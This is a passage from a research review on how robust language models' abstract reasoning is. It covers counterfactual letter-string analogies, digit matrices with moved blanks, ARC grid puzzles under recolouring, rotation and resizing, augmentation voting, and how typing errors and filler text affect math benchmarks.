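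The complicated problems are a poor test of robustness because people and models both did badly on them in the ordinary alphabet, so their accuracy could not fall much further. On problems with one complication, people's accuracy also dropped substantially when symbols replaced letters. GPT-3's average in that column looks close to people's, but the two are not directly comparable because only the human average includes the symbol problems.

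Could the scoring explain the gap on simple problems, since it counts only the designers' preferred rule as correct? Lewis and Mitchell examined a sample of wrong answers and found that 39% of people's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. If those answers counted as correct, people would score roughly 85%, GPT-4 57% and GPT-3 52%, so the gap would remain. (The sample didn't represent all kinds of problem in proportion, so these are rough figures.)

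GPT-3 and GPT-4 also sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which very few people did. Models that fell back on base 10 in the altered arithmetic tests made a similar mistake.

### A moved blank did more harm than new symbols

A digit matrix normally has its blank at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random position in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another:

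```
Original         Blank moved      Symbols
[6] [6] [6]      [6] [6] [6]      [#] [#] [#]
[9] [9] [9]      [9] [9] [9]      [@] [@] [@]
[8] [8] [ ]      [8] [ ] [8]      [%] [%] [ ]
```

A different group of people solved each version, 301 people in all:

| Correct answers (%) | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
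| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |
| Number of answers from people | 1,550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number of answers from each model | 2,916 | 1,466 | 2,100 |

Both models did better than people on the original matrices but much worse than people when the blank moved. The models also had trouble with the new layout on matrices with a single rule. Lewis and Mitchell tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could find the blank. GPT-4 named the right position in all nine cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in six.

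The order of the text may explain the drop. A model can fill a blank at the end of the matrix by predicting what comes next, which is what language models learn to do. If the blank is in the middle, the model has to go back and fill it after reading the rest of the matrix. Lewis and Mitchell did not test this explanation.

Replacing digits with symbols, which is much like recolouring an ARC grid, hardly affected performance. However, symbols have no natural order, so Lewis and Mitchell had to omit the rules in which digits go up or down from the symbol matrices. Webb and colleagues had found those rules harder than the others, so omitting them could hide a small drop. A more detailed breakdown shows such a drop for the models on logic problems, where one cell combines the contents of two others.

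The third kind of problem, story analogies, gave weaker evidence. In each of 18 problems, GPT-4 read a story and chose which of two others was a better analogy to it. It got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 right when it came second, while people scored 78% in both orders. Paraphrasing the correct story lowered GPT-4's total across both orders from 31 out of 36 (86%) to 26 (72%), and people's score from 78% to 70%. A difference of five answers could easily be chance, and GPT-4 still scored slightly higher than people.

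### Did the models understand the new alphabets?

A model might fail these problems simply because it doesn't understand what a new alphabet is. To check, Lewis and Mitchell showed the models each alphabet and asked which letter came after or before a given one. All the models were at least 99% accurate when both letters were in their usual places. The harder cases involved a moved letter or a symbol:

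| Correct answers (%) | Next letter | Previous letter | Next symbol | Previous symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 82 | – | 100 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 75 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

These checks rule out the simplest explanation for GPT-4's errors, since it clearly understood the alphabets well enough to find a letter's neighbour. They are less conclusive for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A successor problem requires finding a neighbour twice, once to recognise the rule and once to apply it. If GPT-3 got each step right 82% of the time, it would solve only about 67% of the problems that involve moved letters in both steps. GPT-3.5 found the previous letter only 49% of the time in alphabets with two moved letters.

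The checks also test only whether the model can find a letter when it is told the relation ("next"). To solve an analogy, the model must first infer the relation from an example, such as *h* changing to *i*.

### Is the difficulty only counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the models' problem was counting. They argue that a solver has to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, and that language models are known to count badly. They tested this by giving GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. They used a fully shuffled alphabet from Hodel and West, who had found in 2023 that GPT-3 did poorly with it. Half the problems involved adjacent letters and half involved letters two places apart.

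On one of the harder problems, GPT-4 used Python to look up the positions, found the rule, and then used Python again to apply it:

```
Alphabet    xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

Example     q  a  h  v   →  q  a  h  m
            13 14 15 16  →  13 14 15 18

Rule        move the last letter two places forward

Target      k  w  b  f   →  k  w  b  t
            4  5  6  7   →  4  5  6  9
```

GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems without code, but when it could run code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 196 people. The code-running version solved only 22.5% when Webb and colleagues told it not to use code, so the improvement came from the code itself. Letting GPT-4 reason step by step without code helped somewhat, but it still scored well below people.

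In a separate test, GPT-4 had to give the distance between two letters, which ranged from −2 to 2. It was right only 10.8% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing at random. This may explain why GPT-4 passed Lewis and Mitchell's checks but failed the analogies. Finding the letter after *t* only requires locating *t* and copying the next letter, whereas working out how *v* relates to *m* requires comparing two positions in a list. The two tests used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, so the comparison is not exact.

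The error counts in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the reply show where code helped. GPT-4 with code attempted ten problems of each kind:

| Solved out of 10, with code | Adjacent letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4 correctly extended a sequence with a gap of two only once, when it used code to measure the gap. In the nine problems it got wrong, it assumed a gap of one without measuring, which supports the counting explanation. It failed all 20 "fix the sequence" problems, though 16 of its answers followed another valid rule. In total it solved 70 of 120 problems, or 58%, with a margin of error of about nine points, so "on par with people" describes the result only loosely.

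Hodel and West published their problems before this GPT-4 version's training cutoff, so the problems might have been in its training data. Webb and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a new shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 scored nearly the same.

### Lewis and Mitchell's answer

Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that a solver must convert letters to numbers. In the same alphabet, if *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*, then *p d i c* becomes *p d i s*. A solver can work this out by seeing that *n* follows *t* and *s* follows *c*, without knowing that *c* is the 24th letter. They also note that code helped less on fixing and sorting sequences, where numbers are less useful, and that Webb and colleagues didn't test code on symbol alphabets.

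Their other objection is that a program that converts the letters to numbers and subtracts them avoids the ability the puzzles are meant to test. Douglas Hofstadter and Mitchell developed letter-string analogies to study general mechanisms of analogy, and deliberately excluded arithmetic on letter positions. Webb and colleagues consider the conversion fairly human, because people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and because GPT-4 did it without being told to.

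Webb and colleagues have the better evidence about their own test problems. Access to code raised GPT-4's score from about a fifth to more than half, which suggests that it could often find the rule once it had the letters' positions. But Lewis and Mitchell are right that finding adjacent letters requires no real counting, and GPT-4 could name a letter's neighbour almost perfectly. Difficulty with counting also can't explain why the models did so badly when the blank moved, since a matrix whose rows each repeat one digit can be solved without counting.

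### Children did better with symbols than the models did

Stevenson and colleagues ran a simpler test with 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. All of them attempted five problems in the ordinary alphabet, then the same five in Greek letters and in a list of symbols. In the first problem, *a b* becomes *a c*, so *g h* becomes *g i*. In the symbol version, \* @ becomes \* %, so ~ $ becomes ~ {. The models were given the Greek letters as words (alpha, beta and so on).

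| Correct answers (%) | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children in the ordinary alphabet but 19 points lower with symbols. The models' prompts included their earlier answers, so they could learn from one alphabet to the next as people could. The prompts also included a worked example that people didn't get.

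Claude 3.5's results are particularly hard to explain by a failure to find neighbouring letters. When Stevenson and colleagues asked it for the letters before and after a given one, it did well in all three alphabets, with little difference between them, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell by 22 points. All four models were worse at finding letters two places away, which may explain part of the loss on the one problem that required this.

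Stevenson and colleagues also tested each rule separately. The models had no trouble repeating a letter in any alphabet, but with symbols they struggled to move backwards or two places forwards. The digit matrices fit this pattern, because the rules Lewis and Mitchell kept when they replaced digits with symbols depend only on which entries are the same. The models therefore seem to handle new symbols when a rule depends on sameness, but to struggle when it depends on the order of an unfamiliar list.

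*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning* (2025) offers a possible reason. It describes components inside the models that turn tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens relate to one another, continue the pattern in those variables, and convert the result back into a token. Such a mechanism could handle "same, same, different" with any symbols, but it would still need a separate source for the order of the alphabet.

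Small models have difficulty moving backwards even in the ordinary alphabet. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a Gemma model given two examples largely solved the successor problems. On predecessor problems, it got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the last letter correctly.

Stevenson and colleagues limited each model answer to ten tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning and may be tight even for four Greek letter names. Children, however, could look back at the list for as long as they liked.

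### Does the gap persist in reasoning models?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of reasoning models on Lewis and Mitchell's variants, so whether the gap persists is unknown. In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) likewise found no systematic assessment of systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor tasks. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out reasoning models because the original claim was about what models could do with simple prompts.

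The gap has probably shrunk a great deal. A reasoning model can number the letters of the alphabet before it answers, and many current systems can run code, which was enough to bring GPT-4 roughly level with people on the shuffled alphabet. Models that solve more than 98% of ARC-AGI-1 should have little trouble with successor problems. Models without special training in reasoning had already shown signs of progress. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on a related kind of analogy, while GPT-4 and Llama 405B did not.

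Models might match people's accuracy while using different rules. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with people on ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. Some models matched people's accuracy when given the grids as text, but their stated rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's did.

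## Does a grid rule survive changes of colour, orientation and size?

Recolouring, rotating or enlarging an ARC puzzle usually leaves its rule intact, because most rules concern relations between cells, such as which ones touch or which shape is largest. Unlike random cell noise, these changes also leave every demonstration correct. A solver that has worked out the rule should therefore do about equally well on every version.

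Many language models do not reliably apply a grid rule when the grid's colours, orientation or size change. One small model trained on small grids solved 64% of new small puzzles but only 6% of large ones with the same rules. Rotating or recolouring a puzzle also often changes which answer a model ranks highest. There is much less evidence about the strongest current models.

### When turning a puzzle changes its rule

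Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, give the condition that a safe transformation φ has to meet:

```
P(s | p) = P(φ(s) | φ(p))
```

A possible answer s must be as likely to be correct for the puzzle p as the transformed answer is for the transformed puzzle. Quarter turns, flips, colour swaps and reordered demonstrations generally meet this condition. A square grid has eight orientations, and the nine colours other than black can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, so one puzzle has about 2.9 million equivalent versions even with the demonstrations in a fixed order.

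Some rules mention a direction, however. In this example, coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid:

```
                Input      Output
Original        0 3 0      0 0 0
                4 0 0      0 0 0
                0 0 0      4 3 0

Turned          0 4 0      4 0 0
clockwise       0 0 3      3 0 0
                0 0 0      0 0 0
```

Rotating a puzzle can make its cells move left instead of down, so the original rule no longer fits. The rotated puzzle still has a clear answer, the original answer rotated the same way. But it may be harder for a solver that expects things to fall, and it doesn't strictly test whether the solver can apply the same rule.

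The experimenter must also rotate every grid. If they rotated only the test input, the demonstrations would still show cells falling, and the correct output would have its coloured cells in the bottom row instead of the left column.

Enlarging a puzzle needs even more care because it can change the rule. If every cell becomes a 2×2 block, "move two cells down" becomes "move four cells down". Making a new, larger puzzle from the same rule is safer.

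A solver can also find a rule that works only for particular colour numbers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ConceptARC in which the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 took the colours that occurred least often, sorted them by number and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the correct output, but the numbers are arbitrary labels. In a row of three different colours, a random recolouring would give the middle one the second-smallest number only a third of the time. Recolouring can therefore expose a shortcut that gives correct answers on the original task.

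### Replacing the digits with random tokens

Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023). They gave 800 ARC problems to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and it solved 85. They then replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, such as "falls" for 8 and "+#" for 6, so that the row 8 6 8 6 became "falls +# falls +#". Across five of these random mappings, the model solved an average of 44 problems.

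The model evidently didn't need digits to solve some of the puzzles. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest that the lower score may be closer to its real ability, because its training data may have included parts of ARC.

Memorisation can't explain the whole loss, though, because accuracy also fell on puzzles that the researchers generated themselves. In these, the model had to infer a combination of operations on a sequence, such as reversing it or repeating part of it. Its average fell from 75% with digits to 58% with random tokens:

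| Sequence puzzles solved (%) | Digits | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 token | 100 | 92 |
| Copy 32 tokens | 100 | 83 |
| 3 operations on 8 tokens | 95 | 62 |
| 7 operations on 8 tokens | 92 | 49 |

Copying involves hardly any rule, so part of the loss must come from difficulty handling strange tokens. But the gap was much wider on puzzles with several operations, which suggests that the model was also worse at inferring or applying the rule.

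Mirchandani and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model vectors that didn't correspond to any token in its training data. On very simple puzzles, such as picking the odd one out of three items, the model did about as well as with ordinary tokens when the new vectors had a similar statistical spread, but worse when they had twice the spread.

### Small models, small grids and large grids

The most detailed evidence on grid size comes from the October 2026 study by Nishat and colleagues. They used generators, which are Python programs that each contain one rule and can make many puzzles from it. A generator works in three steps:

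1. Draw a random input grid, varying the colours, positions, objects and size.
2. Apply the rule to get the output grid.
3. Assemble the demonstrations and a test pair, rejecting any set that leaves the rule ambiguous.

One generator, for example, draws separate horizontal bars and joins them into a stack. The number, length and colours of the bars vary from grid to grid.

Nishat and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, three small models on such puzzles. Qwen3-1.7B is an ordinary language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion parameters but uses only about 2.7 billion at a time. T5Gemma has about 2 billion and uses separate parts to process the prompt and generate the answer. The study had more than 1,000 runs, and the search for good training settings alone covered 624 configurations.

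For the size test, each model trained on 50 puzzles from each of 123 generators. The grids were either small (up to 15×15) or larger than that. The researchers then tested both versions of each model on new puzzles of both sizes, with 20 puzzles from each of 118 of the generators:

| Puzzles solved (%) | Small grids, trained on small | Small grids, trained on large | Large grids, trained on large | Large grids, trained on small |
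|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 51.4 | 65 | 24.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1 | 36.4 | 42.4 | 12.7 |
| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 45 | 33.9 | 5.9 |

Nishat and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B, when trained on small grids, scored 44.2 points lower on large grids than on small ones. When trained on large grids, it scored only 13.6 points lower on small ones. T5Gemma trained on large grids scored 11.1 points higher on small ones.

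These differences combine the effect of an unfamiliar size with the difficulty of the test puzzles. Comparing scores on the same test grids separates the two. Training on the wrong size lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 40.7 points on large grids and 17.1 on small ones. T5Gemma's apparent gain becomes a loss of 19.4 points in this comparison, because the version trained on small grids did much better on the same small puzzles.

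Exact-match scoring could account for much of the fall on large grids. If small grids have 100 cells, large ones have 400, and errors in different cells are independent, a model that solves 68.5% of the small grids would solve 0.685⁴, or 22%, of the large ones. That is close to Qwen3-1.7B's 24.3%. The model might be applying the rule equally well at both sizes and failing more often on large grids because they have more cells to get right.

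The fall on small grids is harder to explain this way. By the same calculation, a model that solves 65% of the large grids should solve about 90% of the small ones, but Qwen3-1.7B solved only 51.4%. The calculation uses invented grid sizes and assumes that errors are independent, which real errors aren't, but more cells should make a puzzle harder in any case. The model's skill therefore depended partly on the sizes it had trained on. One likely reason is that the distance in the text between a cell and the one below it changes with the grid's width.

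T5Gemma seems to have had trouble with long prompts in general. When the number of demonstrations rose from one to four, its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 23.4%, even though four demonstrations contain more evidence about the rule. Over the same range, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 36.7% to 51.9%.

### Why the fall from 54.4% to 3.5% is hard to interpret

Nishat and colleagues also tested the models on the original ARC evaluation puzzles. Qwen3-1.7B had solved 54.4% of new puzzles from generators it had trained on, but it solved at most 3.5% of the original ones. This result is much worse than the one on large grids, but the original puzzles are generally harder, and many have rules that the model never trained on. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each difference.

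The 3.5% and 54.4% are also each the best of several scores. Nishat and colleagues tested nine copies of Qwen3-1.7B, saved at different points in training, and their scores ranged from 0.25% to 3.5%, or from 1 to 14 of 400 puzzles. The 54.4% is the top score from a search over training settings, measured on the same puzzles that the researchers used to compare those settings.

The 54.4% average also hides large differences between rules. In a separate check of 191 familiar generators, Qwen3-1.7B solved more than 80% of the puzzles from about 50 of them and almost none from many others. Low scores on the original puzzles are less surprising if the model hadn't learned many of the rules it trained on.

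A cleaner test of new rules would use only generators kept out of training. The study's method allows this, but Nishat and colleagues report no results from such a test.

Larger models did better after similar training. Franzen and colleagues fine-tuned models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on generated variants of ARC's training tasks. With two guesses per task, these models solved 14.9% and 18.3% of the public evaluation set, respectively, before the further steps described below. Training on generated puzzles therefore does not always lead to a score as low as 3.5%.

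### Writing a program instead of a grid

When Nishat and colleagues trained the models to write the rule as a Python program instead of writing the output grid, all three did better:

| Puzzles solved (%) | Output grid | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.3 | 52.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 33.7 | 59.0 |
| T5Gemma | 0.0 | 16.1 |

A program avoids the slips that come from writing out hundreds of cells. The same loop can process a 5×5 or a 30×30 grid, so programs might reduce the losses from changing the grid's size. Nishat and colleagues didn't combine the two experiments, so this is untested.

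The models may have achieved this gain by recognising a familiar family of puzzles and recalling its program, rather than by working out each rule from the demonstrations, because they had trained on programs for the same families. T5Gemma's 0% is a misleading measure of its ability, since after longer training it solved 21.1% of puzzles by writing grids in another part of the study.

Models also tend to solve different puzzles when they write programs than when they answer directly. Franzen and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen-Ding Li and colleagues in which models solved 38% of ARC tasks with programs and 43% with direct answers. Combining the two methods raised the score to 56.75%.

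### How augmentation voting works

If a model gives different answers to different versions of a puzzle, one can compare those answers to find the most reliable one. This method, augmentation voting, has four steps:

1. Transform the whole puzzle in several ways, for example by turning every grid or swapping two colours.
2. Ask the model to solve each version.
3. Reverse the transformation on each answer.
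4. Count how often each answer occurs and submit the most common one, or the top two if the rules allow two guesses.

Suppose the input with the falling cells is the test input, and the model makes a mistake on one of four versions:

| Version | Model's answer | Answer after reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 000 / 000 / 430 | 000 / 000 / 430 |
| Turned clockwise | 400 / 300 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 430 |
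| Upside down | 400 / 030 / 000 | 000 / 030 / 400 |
| Colours 3 and 4 swapped | 000 / 000 / 340 | 000 / 000 / 430 |

The correct answer wins by three votes to one.

Researchers began transforming puzzles for language models partly because these models read a grid as a single line of text. To offset this disadvantage, *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) added a rotated version of the puzzle and a transposed one, with rows and columns swapped.

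Franzen and colleagues replaced the vote count with probabilities. Their model proposed answers to 16 versions of each puzzle. They then made 16 new versions, calculated how probable the model considered each proposed answer in each version, and multiplied the 16 probabilities. The two answers with the highest products became the guesses. The table shows how the score on the 400 public evaluation tasks rose as they added each part of the method:

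| Tasks solved with two guesses (%) | 3-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 14.9 | 18.3 |
| + extra training on the test tasks' own demonstrations | 40.9 | 44.5 |
| + answers from 16 versions | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| + choice by multiplied probabilities | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| + more systematic search for answers | 61.4 | 71.6 |

The rise from 44.5% to 62.5% probably overstates the benefit of transforming the puzzle, because the model also got 16 attempts instead of 2. A fair comparison would give the model 16 attempts at the unchanged puzzle.

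Another comparison avoids this problem by keeping the proposed answers the same and changing only how to choose between them. The correct answer was among the 8-billion-parameter model's proposals for 76.0% of the tasks. Choosing the answers with the highest probability in any single version solved 63.5%. Averaging each answer's probabilities across versions solved 66.6%, and multiplying them solved 71.6%.

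Multiplication helps because it penalises an answer that looks wrong in even one version. Here is an invented example with three versions:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.008 |
| Correct answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.125 |

The wrong answer has the higher sum, but the correct one has the higher product.

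### What the need for voting reveals

A model that treated every version of a puzzle alike would gain nothing from combining them. Franzen and colleagues show this with a known theorem:

```
KL(P ‖ combined) = average of KL(P ‖ version j) + log Z,    where log Z ≤ 0
```

P is the true distribution over answers, and KL measures how far the model's distribution is from it. The combined distribution comes from taking the geometric mean of each answer's probabilities across the versions, then dividing by Z, the sum of these means, so that the total is 1. If all versions agree, Z is 1, log Z is 0, and combining them makes no difference. If there are two possible answers, and one version gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while another gives 0.2 and 0.8, then

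```
Z = √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8
log Z = −0.22
```

The combined distribution is then closer to the truth than the two versions are on average. The more the versions disagree, the larger this gain.

Multiplying the probabilities helped, which shows that the model's judgement depended on colour, orientation or the order of the demonstrations. Random sampling can't explain the differences between them, because Franzen and colleagues calculated the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from sampled answers.

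The model may still have learned the rule. It writes the output one cell at a time from the top left, which is harder in some orientations. When cells fall to the bottom, the top row of the output depends on cells in the rows below. After a quarter turn, each output row depends on only one input row. A model that had learned the rule equally well in both orientations could easily make more mistakes in the first. Franzen and colleagues also point out that a model may have to write a cell before it has worked out the information it needs, and that later cells then build on the error.

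Much smaller networks trained specifically for such puzzles also rely on voting. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, tested a network with about 7 million parameters on roughly 880 versions of each test input. The network gave 267 different answers per puzzle on average, and the most common one received 41% of the votes. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, used 1,000 versions of each puzzle and reached 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 11.67% on ARC-AGI-2. An alternative is to build the symmetry into the network. Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, did this for colours, which guarantees that recolouring a puzzle only recolours the answer.

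### Are frontier models still sensitive to the format?

Large reasoning models can also lose accuracy when the rule stays the same but the puzzle is shown as an image instead of text. Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 on the ConceptARC puzzles in both formats. At medium reasoning effort and without tools, it solved 77.1% of them as text but only 5.6% as images. A substantial share of the rules that models wrote for the images were still the intended ones, so the models often recognised the rule but failed to produce the right grid.

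Recolouring might also affect such models, because the rules they find sometimes depend on the colour numbers. In another ConceptARC puzzle that Beger and colleagues describe, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, using the colour numbers to break ties, and removed the first two. That rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong output.

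Swapping the digits among themselves in every grid would show how often such rules affect the answers, because it changes the order of the colours but keeps the familiar format.

There appears to be no public test of the strongest late-2026 models on rotated, recoloured or enlarged puzzles. These models are probably much less sensitive to size than the small models, since they solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, which contains grids of many sizes.

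## How much do typing errors, rewording and irrelevant text matter?

Most of the evidence on wording comes from mathematics and logic problems written in ordinary language. Researchers misspell, reword or pad the problems and check whether the model's answer changes. Filler words and paraphrases usually do little harm. Typing errors do more, especially when they change a number, but how much more depends heavily on the design of the test.

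Only part of this carries over to abstract puzzles. Unlike a word problem, which states what to work out, a puzzle requires the solver to infer the rule. Ordinary text is also redundant, so a reader can correct "expkains" from the rest of the sentence. The instructions in an ARC prompt are redundant too, so results on misspelled words probably apply to them. But the grids consist of digits, and a mistyped digit is usually another digit, so a typing error there has the same effect as a changed cell.

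### Typing errors and filler words

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three changes: replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key ("expkains"), swapping two adjacent letters ("meltde") and adding filler such as "um" or "you know". At a severity of 0.1, the first two alter one character in 10% of the words.

They tested four open-weights models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and repeating each test with three random seeds. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, and HellaSwag asks how a passage continues. The fourth, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems in words, and swapped letters did the most damage there:

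| GSM8K problems solved (%) | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 37.8 |

Filler changed the scores by less than two points on every benchmark. On BoolQ, the two kinds of typing error lowered scores by 5 to 12 points. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B lost 13 points on 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters but only one point with neighbouring-key errors.

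### Did reasoning make GPT-5.4 more fragile?

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and at high effort, on 100 questions from each benchmark. Its average accuracy on clean text was about the same either way (0.908 and 0.905). Neighbouring-key errors lowered it by 0.093 without reasoning and by 0.147 with reasoning, which is 1.6 times as much. The average hides large differences between the benchmarks:

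| Loss from neighbouring-key errors (points) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 |

Much of the 5.4-point gap comes from HellaSwag. If it is left out, the average loss is 10.3 points without reasoning and 12.0 with it. On PIQA, reasoning halved the loss. Chance could explain the overall gap, because with 400 questions in total its standard error is roughly 3.5 points if the four averages are independent. Swapping letters also caused a larger average loss with reasoning (8.7 points) than without it (5.0 points).

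Zhu and colleagues suggest that an early misreading affects more steps when the chain of reasoning is long. But in *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typing errors, missing words and extra spaces, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Reasoning doesn't remove the effect of typing errors, but there is little evidence that it makes the effect worse.

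### Broken words or wrong numbers?

Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the tokeniser. It splits a misspelled word into unusual tokens, and these receive too much of the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from the others.

Their own data suggest a simpler cause for part of the loss on GSM8K. Among problems that the models had solved on clean text, swapping characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when a swap hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. A swap can turn 48 into 84, which changes the problem, and a model that solves the new problem correctly still gets no credit, as in the mirror task with the added 9. A reader who sees only "84" can't know that the writer meant 48, although Zhu and colleagues describe their changes as preserving the intended meaning.

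The 33% shows that errors in words matter too, but it is less clear that broken tokens are the reason. In a test on 500 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.4% of the clean versions, 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors and 66.2% with neutral padding that made the prompt equally long. The last two scores differ by only ten problems. With swapped letters the model solved 68.2%, more than with the padding, although they had lowered its score by 28 points in the main experiment. Broken tokens can't explain such different results at the same severity.

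Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, tested the effect of broken tokens alone by leaving the text of GSM8K problems unchanged but giving the models every character as a separate token. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. This suggests that splitting words into fragments does little harm if the spelling is correct. However, these models are larger than the four in the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, and smaller models may lose more accuracy.

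Zhuo and colleagues then changed the letters. They either shuffled all the letters of a word or put four typing errors into it: a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion. Qwen3-30B, with reasoning off, got these scores:

| Share of eligible words altered | Shuffled letters, solved (%) | Four typing errors per word, solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| 30% | 71.6 | 48.2 |
| 50% | 60.5 | 29.5 |
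| 100% | 40.7 | 1.1 |

Zhuo and colleagues call this robustness remarkable, which is a fair description of the results for shuffled text. The model still solved two in five problems when every eligible word was scrambled, so that "takes" might become "tskea". The typing errors reduced accuracy more, probably because deleting or substituting a letter removes it, while shuffling keeps every letter.

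This experiment also left every numeral unchanged, because Zhuo and colleagues altered only words made up entirely of letters and at least three letters long. That may be why a model could withstand so much more corruption than in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where only one word in ten contained an error. An ARC grid consists only of numerals, so it has no redundant words, and any corruption would change a numeral.

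### Can a model clean up the text first?

Correcting the text before solving the problem has had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions on Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 questions per test. Warning the model about noise lowered its accuracy on BoolQ and GSM8K for both kinds of typing error. Having the model rewrite the text first recovered half of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors on GSM8K, but it reduced accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13% because the model changed parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

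In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered school mathematics problems to imitate the messy input of real users. The noise lowered the performance of open models such as Llama and Qwen, while closed models were more robust. Asking the models to refine the problem before solving it raised performance by 2–12%. Training them to do this raised performance by 4–13% with worked examples and by 3–25% with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

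The kind of noise may explain part of the difference. A model can delete an irrelevant detail or reorganise a confusing sentence, but it can't restore a number that the text no longer contains. In an ARC task, other demonstrations or the symmetry of a grid may reveal the original value of a changed cell, so a cleaning step has more information to use than in a word problem that gives each number once.

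### Five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) is the best-known study of irrelevant text, though the models it tested are now old. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions, while Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

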